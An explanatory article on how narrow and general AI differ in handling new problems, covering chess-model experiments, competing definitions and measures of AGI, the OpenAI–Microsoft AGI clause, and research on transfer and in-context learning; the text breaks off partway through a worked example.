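# General and narrow AI: how they differ in handling new problems, and why it matters for society

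## What is the difference between narrow and general AI?

Narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a spam filter, can competently do one task or a limited family of tasks, and its makers must rebuild or retrain it before it can do anything else. General AI, more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would handle about the same range of cognitive problems as a person, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about exactly how to define AGI and whether any existing system comes close to it. Even so, some governments now refer to AGI in their official strategies, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

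### Training, skills and new problems

Most current AI systems are models, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train a model by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the difference.

For example, in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model with 270 million parameters to choose chess moves. They used about 525 million positions from online games, each paired with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. They did not give the model the rules, but after training it made a legal move in all 1,000 ordinary positions in their test set.

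A skill here is a reliable ability to do a kind of task, such as making legal chess moves or spotting a checkmate. A trained model's skills are stored in its parameters, while those of older programs are in code that people wrote by hand.

A problem is new to a model if the training data did not contain it, but some new problems are less familiar than others. After a dozen or two moves, chess players have usually reached a position that nobody has seen before, and any decent chess model can handle it because it resembles positions in the training data. A board with three white queens is new in a stronger sense if the training data never included one. Researchers call such a case "out-of-distribution". Mészáros and colleagues studied it by removing all boards with three white queens, which made up less than 0.5% of the positions, from the training data and then testing the model on boards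 of that kind.

 

### Three systems outside their design

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the classic chess program as having two parts. A search function looks ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. Alan Turing proposed this combination in 1952, and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Horde is a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, cannot play Horde because it plays for checkmate and White has no king to mate. Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, which has built-in support for variants, for their Horde games. A person who plays chess can start a game of Horde after one sentence of explanation, though they may not play it well.

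A protein-structure predictor cannot understand requests outside its field. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) credit it with exceeding all human scientists at this task. Biologists write amino acids as single letters, and every letter in PLEASE TRANSLATE THIS stands for one. If someone entered that request, a structure predictor would treat it as a chain of nineteen amino acids and, at best, return a shape.

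A language model learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its makers did not build it to play chess, but chess moves can be written as text, so anyone can ask it for one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares several generations of OpenAI's models in this way. In unfamiliar positions, GPT-3.5 proposed a legal move only 4.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% in familiar ones. GPT-5 did far better, but with a moderate amount of reasoning it still proposed illegal moves in 12.4% of the unfamiliar positions. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so this figure doesn't describe the latest ones. Of the three systems, only the language model can attempt all three jobs in some form, but it is less reliable at chess than a beginner who has learnt the rules.

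### Using a skill and learning one

IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* gives the usual definition of AGI, a system that would apply what it had already learnt to new tasks in a different context, without people retraining it, and so could learn any intellectual task that a human can. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* also lists acquiring new skills and carrying knowledge between settings together, but these are separate abilities, and a system may be good at one and poor at the other.

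Transfer is using a skill learnt on one problem to do better on another. Skill acquisition is learning a new skill, and a natural way to measure it is by how much experience the system needs to learn that skill.

In a well-known proposed test for AGI, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A human visitor can do this without learning a new skill, even though the kitchen and coffee maker are unfamiliar. The visitor already knows how to open doors, read labels, pour water and guess that the mugs are near the sink, and only has to find out where things are. If the host then asks for a leaf drawn in the milk foam, the visitor will probably have to acquire a new skill through practice.

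Many unfamiliar problems, such as driving a hire car or filling in a form from a different tax office, are like the pot of coffee. A system that has many skills and transfers them well could therefore handle many of these problems while learning very little. So success on an unfamiliar problem is not, by itself, evidence that a system can learn new skills.

Transfer to new problems can be partial. The chess model of Mészáros and colleagues carried over its ability to make legal moves to unfamiliar positions much better than its ability to choose good ones. On the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, it made a legal move 96% of the time, but its move matched Stockfish's first choice only 23% of the time, against 56% on ordinary test positions. Part of that drop is harmless, since an opening position offers many reasonable moves, and the model's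 move was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time. On artificial boards with as many as fifteen white knights, the model still moved legally in 90% of cases, but agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell to 2%.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns a game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no examples of human play. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used it to explore nine small changes to chess, including a ban on castling and pawns that can step sideways. They trained it from scratch for each change, for a million steps of 4,096 positions, or about four billion training positions per variant. The learning method is fairly general, but each trained network is specialized for one set of rules. The researchers retrained because they wanted near-optimal play under every rule set, so the retraining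 does not prove that the ordinary chess network would have failed without castling. By contrast, the grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones could draw on their existing knowledge of chess when they played a match without castling in December 2019.

### Performance, autonomy and consciousness

Generality is how wide a range of problems a system can handle, as distinct from how well it handles each one. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd treats the two as independent scales and gives an example of most combinations: a bad chess program is narrow and weak, Deep Blue is narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an early language model, is perhaps general and weak. Beating every human at one task therefore doesn't show that a system is general. AlphaFold, for example, outperforms every human at predicting protein structures but cannot translate a sentence.

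Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding each step. AI researchers now use "agent" to mean a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article, lists five levels of autonomy: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A self-driving car chooses its speed and when to brake for a whole journey, but Bergmann and Downie count the models behind it as narrow because they are competent only at driving. A language model that answers one question and then waits can handle a far wider range of tasks, with almost no autonomy. Some definitions of AGI nevertheless include autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems".

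People confuse general AI with conscious AI largely because of an older phrase, "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. In 1980 he argued against that claim by imagining an English speaker in a closed room who answers Chinese messages by following written instructions, without understanding any Chinese. If Searle is right, a machine might handle every problem a person can and still have no mind, and even if he is wrong, a conscious machine would not necessarily be able to handle a wide range of problems.

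IBM's pages are inconsistent about whether "strong AI" means the same thing as AGI. One page treats the terms as synonyms, while Bergmann and Downie, also writing for IBM, warn that they are not. The looser usage also appears in UNLV's guide *What is AI?*, in a table adapted from IBM.

### Where the words come from

The founders of the field wanted general machines. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, was based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence*). In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

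Progress came instead on particular tasks, such as chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting. By the late 1990s some researchers felt that their colleagues had lost sight of the original aim. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "AGI" became popular as an attempt to return to it. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that separated the people supposedly doing meaningful work from everyone else. She adds that much of the "narrow" work later helped the whole field. The history of game programs supports her point. Plaat describes how they moved from relying on hand-made chess knowledge to learning for themselves.

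The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not be "conscious".

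The phrase spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learnt of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, but Bergmann and Downie date it to 2007.

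The futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel disliked the more common opposite, "weak AI", because he thought it needlessly insulted people who had built systems as good at chess as Deep Blue.

### A scale with no natural gap

Goertzel also had doubts about the word "general". He wrote that every real system has limits and handles some problems better than others, though some systems are more general than others. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems require different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Even if no single, all-purpose intelligence exists, one system can still handle a wider range of problems than another.

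Narrow and general AI systems can be compared by what it takes to move them to a new problem. Programmers have to write new code before Stockfish can play Horde. If a rule about pawns changes, engineers have to give AlphaZero the new rule and put it through another long training run. With a language model, a user just types a different request, and the result may be good or poor.

Dividing AI systems into narrow and general obscures these differences. IBM classes ChatGPT as narrow because its only task is text-based chat, but people use chat to ask for translations, computer code and chess moves. A category that includes both ChatGPT and Deep Blue gives little information about either. Calling ChatGPT general without qualification would obscure its illegal chess moves. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who think that leading language models already count as AGI, propose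 a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no answer.

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected a messy series of improvements to gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. Todd accepts that any cut-off is ultimately arbitrary, but he sees a reason to put one at the human level. In his view, a system with a narrower range than a person's remains a tool, while one that could do almost everything a person can might act more like an additional worker.

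## How do the definitions of general AI disagree?

Researchers who set the cut-off for AGI at the human level disagree about what to measure. Some look at how well a system does across many situations, some at how little practice it needs to learn something new, and some at whether it could do people's jobs. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a model trained to do ten thousand office tasks well might still be slow to learn a new one.

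### Achieving goals in many environments

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one. Intelligence, they wrote, measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this combines two ideas, skill at tasks and adaptation to different ones. An environment is anything in which an agent can act and earn a reward, such as a board game, a maze or a market. Legg and Hutter also turned their statement into a formula:

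$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbol π stands for the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose each action from everything it has observed so far. The symbol μ stands for a single environment, and E for the set of all environments a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E, with each reward multiplied by 2 to the power of minus K(μ).

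Simple environments therefore count for more, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and so weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.5. An agent that earned 70% of the reward in all three would beat it with about 0.61, but one that earned 50% in all three would score only about 0.44. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

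The formula can rank agents, but it sets no minimum score for counting as general. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Program length also depends on the programming language, so two researchers who chose different languages could rank the same agents differently. An agent whose makers built in good strategies can also score as high as one that worked them out for itself.

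### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, who worked at Google when he wrote his paper, thinks this last difference is what matters. Developers can make a program skilled at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. When a person plays chess well, others can infer that the person is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. They can't infer this about a chess program, because its skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had.

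Chollet also grades generalisation, the ability to handle cases that differ from past ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete list of positions does not generalise at all. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar kind, such as new photos for a program that tells cats from dogs. Broad generalisation covers a category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is Wozniak's coffee test. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract similarities with earlier ones. People can do this within limits. Chollet adds that a problem should be new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers who foresee a problem can build in the answer.

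His full formula is long, but a simplified version for a single task is:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system could have learnt during practice. It is zero if practice covered everything in the test. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received during practice. Replaying an identical game therefore adds no experience. Chollet averages the result over a range of tasks to get the system's overall intelligence.

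Suppose two programs learn a new card game and become equally good at it, so that skill is 1 for both. Both have priors of 0.1 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The first program learns from a few dozen games, which amount to an experience of 0.1. The second needs many thousands of varied games, which amount to 0.7. The first scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, and the second scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. By this measure the first is four times as intelligent, even though they play equally well. A third program, whose makers wrote most of the strategy into its code, might have priors of 0.7 and an experience of 0.1, so it would also score 0.5.

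Chollet's quantities are hard to measure outside invented examples because he defines them by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter define complexity. Language models make measurement harder, because their training text may have included the rules of the card game and advice on how to play it, and outsiders usually can't tell how much. Chollet's substitute for the formula is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that should require little knowledge beyond what people have almost from birth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a review of AGI definitions, raises the worry that such a test might measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them probably has a real gap in its abilities.

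### Breadth and depth as separate scales

Legg returned to the problem in 2023 as part of a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris. Their framework, *Levels of AGI*, rates how well a system performs and, separately, whether it is narrow or general. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled adult, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

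Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the leading chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They thought the usual idea of AGI best matched "Competent AGI", a level no public system had then reached. Their framework has five levels of performance but only two of breadth, so a system that handles five kinds of task and one that handles five hundred could both be classed as narrow.

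Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality more finely, into five degrees. They treat it as one of four properties of an AI agent, alongside autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy (the power to affect its surroundings). They profile the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car, ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 with access to software tools. Because they aim to help regulators match rules to systems, they don't need to set a point at which an agent becomes AGI. A driverless car, for example, calls for different checks from a chatbot that only answers questions.

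### Matching a person's mental abilities

Psychologists have given people tests of mental ability for over a century. By studying which scores tend to rise and fall together, they have sorted the abilities into groups, and the best-supported scheme is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use it to test whether an AI system can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a system has to score 100% to count as AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models:

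| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

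GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since released several generations of models. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

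A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90% in total, but it would be unable to retain what it learned from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, though the theory itself does not require this. Aguilera Briones adds that a test validated on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. For example, reciting a long list of digits shows that a person has a good memory, but a program may simply have the list in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they warn that their score does not directly predict how many jobs AI will automate.

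Google DeepMind published a similar scheme in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten faculties, but the set is different and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Speed isn't one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware, but the paper recommends measuring it separately.

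In the test by Burnell and colleagues, researchers give the system a wide range of tasks it has not seen, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They calculate the share of these adults that the system outperforms in each of ten faculties. The ten results are kept separate instead of being combined into a single total, so a high score in mathematics does not offset a low score in memory. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match nearly everyone, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that.

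This is still only a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties lack good tests, including learning, attention and metacognition. They also want to test the whole system, including its harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. They concede the odd consequence that the same model would seem more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator.

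### Doing paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without a human-like mind. For example, a model with no long-term memory of its own might do an accountant's job by keeping detailed notes in a file. Another system could have excellent memory and reasoning but not meet the definition, because it cost more to run than an accountant's salary and no firm would use it. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that economic value is not a cognitive property, but sees why people like the definition, since effects on work are a large part of why AGI matters.

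The charter does not specify which jobs count, how much supervision is allowed or how cheap the system must be. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, still cite it as OpenAI's definition, but object that testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Small differences in wording can also change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey that Aguilera Briones cites, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116, although machines that could do every task in every job could presumably do the jobs.

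The definition of AGI also had financial consequences for OpenAI through its contract with Microsoft, a major investor licensed to use its technology. According to Aguilera Briones, the terms in force from 2019 let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as reached when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that threshold with one very profitable narrow product.

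In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025), and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last until AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

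The companies removed much of this conflict in April 2026, two months after saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Microsoft (2026) says its licence now runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer, concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents don't show whether the panel still has a role. Either way, under the published terms, a declaration of AGI would no longer end OpenAI's payments.

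### Objections to the whole idea

Most of these definitions use people as the example of general intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, planning and recognising objects, and people don't notice the many problems they cannot handle. Magnus Carlsen seems superb at chess only when compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can run a program that easily beats him.

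Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that with realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the range of things a person can learn, such as law, plumbing or Portuguese, is wide compared with any chess engine's but very small compared with everything a computer could compute.

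Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every problem. They conclude that a definition covering all computable tasks sets an impossible goal. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and their formula compares agents without requiring any of them to succeed everywhere. A better argument is that resources are limited, so a system that has to predict protein structures and also fold laundry will probably be worse at proteins than one built only for proteins, unless it contains a specialised part for each job. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common.

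They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns. They admit that this is close to Chollet's definition, and they leave open what makes a task useful. Such a system could learn a wider range of tasks than any person, so much of their objection is to the word "general". They disagree more substantially with other researchers about how to build it, since they expect a collection of specialised models to do better than one model built to do everything.

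Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls a system narrow if a person has to change it whenever a new situation calls for new behaviour, and thinks that counting tasks is the wrong way to tell narrow from general AI. By his definition, most large language models are narrow although they can do hundreds of things, because people keep rewriting their prompts, retraining them and choosing which documents to give them.

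Kriuk measures adaptivity by counting the settings people must choose by hand, such as how quickly a model adjusts its parameters during training. If a specialised system needs 50 such settings, and a more adaptive one needs 10 and performs 90% as well, the adaptive system's index is (1 − 10/50) × 0.9, or 0.72. A system can score well on a very small family of tasks, so the index means little unless the tasks are specified.

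Kriuk's definition identifies work that a simple count of tasks would miss, but ordinary instructions are a problem for it. If a prompt counts as a person adapting the system, then a manager who asks an office worker to switch from invoices to travel bookings should count as adapting the worker, and people would be narrow too. The definition would be more convincing if it separated telling a system what to do from showing it how.

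*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as the field's main goal. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, where people use the same word for different goals and don't notice that they disagree. Another is "generality debt", where researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper also criticises definitions that look purely technical but contain value judgements, such as Legg and Hutter's, which weights environments by simplicity regardless of how much they matter to anyone.

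Chollet agrees that vague goals have held the field back, but he wants to fix this with a precise definition and a test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that tests like ARC help, because researchers and the press start chasing the top score. They prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people and disciplines. Their argument is about what researchers should try to build, and it does not show that generality is impossible to measure. Companies may also build very general systems whether or not academics think that is a good goal.

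### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones examined how much the choice of definition matters by judging one claim under different families of definitions. The claim, a composite of arguments that people made between 2023 and 2025, was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Similar arguments appeared again in 2026. Aguilera Briones also included a family of definitions common in everyday debate, in which a system counts as AGI if it beats people at a broad set of tasks, with neither the tasks nor the people fixed in advance.

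| What the definition measures | Is the claim true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | It can be | Depends on accepting the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Paid work | Undecided | No evidence that AI had replaced workers across the economy |
| Breadth and depth | No | Morris and colleagues rated the systems they assessed as only "Emerging" |
| Human mental abilities | No | Serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
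| Efficiency at learning new skills | No | The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of ARC puzzles that people find easy |
| None (sceptics who reject any single definition) | No verdict | These sceptics refuse a yes-or-no answer |

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". A system may do better than such an adult on essays, code and exam questions. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same phrase, but they require the system to match the adult in all ten abilities, including remembering last week's conversation. A claim that a system matches a well-educated adult therefore sounds as if the system meets their standard, when it may only match the adult on tasks like essays, code and exam questions.

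The individual verdicts are less secure than the general point. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring alone, and says independent reviewers still need to check whether they reach the same results. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, has since reported much higher scores from newer systems, so the verdict on learning new skills could change.

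People who think AGI has arrived can reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong abilities. If a system can do most of what an educated adult is paid to do, an employer may not care whether it remembers things as a person does or can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another, but thinks people should make it openly and disclose what they stand to gain. A company raising money to build AGI, for example, may benefit from a definition that its next product will meet.

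## How does an AI system apply a learnt skill to a new problem?

An AI system can apply a learnt skill to a new problem through its parameters or through the text in its input, such as examples, notes and its own working. Changes to the parameters last, but they require training and can damage other skills. Adding text is quick, but the system can lose it just as quickly. Most current systems rely on both. AlphaZero carried nothing over from one type of game to another, which makes it a useful baseline.

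### One method, three networks

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For any position, its network gives each move a probability and estimates the result of the game. A search then uses these numbers to look ahead and find better moves than the network would choose alone. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its probabilities closer to the search's choices.

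Nothing in this procedure is specific to one game. The researchers used the same settings for all three games, except for random noise, which they scaled to the number of legal moves. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters. With 5,000 specialised chips generating practice games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours and the champion program Elmo at shogi in under two. In matches of 100 games, the finished networks won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo.

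A chess player who takes up shogi already understands checkmate, but AlphaZero's shogi network began with random moves. It could not have used the chess network directly, because shogi has a larger board and different moves. AlphaZero's general method produced three narrow systems, one each for chess, shogi and Go. As with the chess variants, the separate training does not prove that transfer would have failed.

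### Starting from a pre-trained model

The early layers of a neural network turn the input into features, which are patterns that later layers can use. Many features are useful for more than one task. In a language model, one feature might mark that a word names a place, and another that a bracket is still open. Pre-training produces many features, because predicting the next word of a recipe, a court ruling and a computer program requires many different ones. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters instead of random ones, so it can reuse these features and mostly change how the network combines them.

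One network can learn many games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on 100 games and puzzles at once. They drew every game as a grid of text characters, with a key to the symbols and a list of named actions, so the model could read them all in the same way. After only 100 updates, each based on 1,024 attempts, its average score on new instances of the same games had risen from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

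That is far from mastery, whereas AlphaZero played each of its games at a superhuman level. The figures also don't separate the effect of pre-training from that of the new training. But the model started with the ability to read a key and follow written rules, which AlphaZero's networks never had.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A user who wants dates in an unusual format can paste three correct examples into the prompt, followed by a date to convert. The model follows the pattern with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. This ability depends on pre-training, which sets the parameters so that the network picks up patterns from earlier text and continues them. A pattern unlike any in the training data is harder for the model to follow.

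Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with small models and an artificial problem that let them control exactly how many different tasks a model saw in training. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied eight input numbers by eight weights and added up the results, plus a small random error. Each training sequence gave the model worked examples of one rule, and the model had to predict the next answer. The researchers varied the number of rules between models, kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million, and then tested the models on new rules.

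Models trained on up to about 64 rules did very well on those rules but badly on new ones, because they treated each new rule as a mixture of the old ones. Performance on new rules improved as the number of training rules grew, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Extra examples of the same rules pushed models below the threshold towards memorising them, but made models above it better at new rules. The answers of models above the threshold came close to those of ridge regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a rule to data. The models that could handle new rules did slightly worse on the old ones than a perfect memoriser would have. Larger models needed more distinct rules to reach the threshold.

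The number of training tasks matters less if they are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used rules with ten weights, so that each rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space and the angle between two directions measures how different the rules are. They trained 12 models, each on rules within a certain angle of one fixed direction, from 15° up to 180°, which includes every rule. When the angle was below about 120°, a model did well only on rules within that range. Above that, it did about equally well on all rules, including those almost opposite to the fixed direction. Adding random error to the examples raised this threshold to about 135°.

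The models extended their skill to the rules least like their reference direction only once training had covered nearly all the others. In ten dimensions, the rules within 120° of a fixed direction make up about 94% of all possible rules, and those within 135° make up over 99%. Models trained on narrower ranges, down to 45°, carried over only part of their skill to rules outside their range. Given only a few examples of a rule from their own range, the narrowly trained models predicted better than ordinary least squares, a general-purpose method that assumes nothing about which rules are likely.

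*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar threshold when the training tasks follow a structure instead of varying evenly in every direction. But all these experiments used small models and simple mathematical rules, and nobody can count the tasks in a language model's training text. The results support the claim that variety in training helps a model handle unseen tasks, but they don't show how much variety a large model needs.

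### Reasoning and retraining on the spot

Many language models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, without any change to their parameters. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can break an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts and check its work.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured the effect in Craftax, a game in which the player explores nine floors, gathers resources and prepares for dangers further down. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played five games at each of several levels of reasoning effort. With a basic harness that supplied only the instructions and the game history, the score rose with more reasoning, then levelled off at around 11% of the maximum. With a harness that also kept notes and gave advice about the current floor, the score reached 15.8% at the highest effort. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 51.4% with the same notes and advice,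 but it played only one game.

The format in which a model receives a problem can affect its performance more than the amount of reasoning does. With the same rules, notes and high reasoning effort, Sol averaged 11.4% when it saw the game as a grid of characters, 3.7% when it saw an image, and 0.3% when it read the game's original text descriptions. The grid probably helps because it shows directly which objects are next to each other, whereas the text descriptions give coordinates from which the model has to reconstruct a map. A system may therefore fail to apply a skill it has to a new problem because of the problem's format.

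The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning improves one answer but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards. Test-time training goes further by briefly retraining the model when a new problem arrives. In one version, the system uses the examples that come with the problem to make a few small updates to its parameters, and then answers. Its operators can keep the updated parameters or restore the old ones.

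### The same task by two routes

An invented example shows how retraining differs from in-context learning. A customer has two receipts from a courier, £3 for a 1 km delivery and £6 for 2 km, and asks an AI system the price for 4 km. The courier charges £3 per kilometre, so the right answer is £12, but nobody has told the system the rate.

For the in-context route, suppose that the receipts go into the prompt of a model that behaves like ridge regression, as the models with varied training did in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. It estimates the rate, w, as follows:

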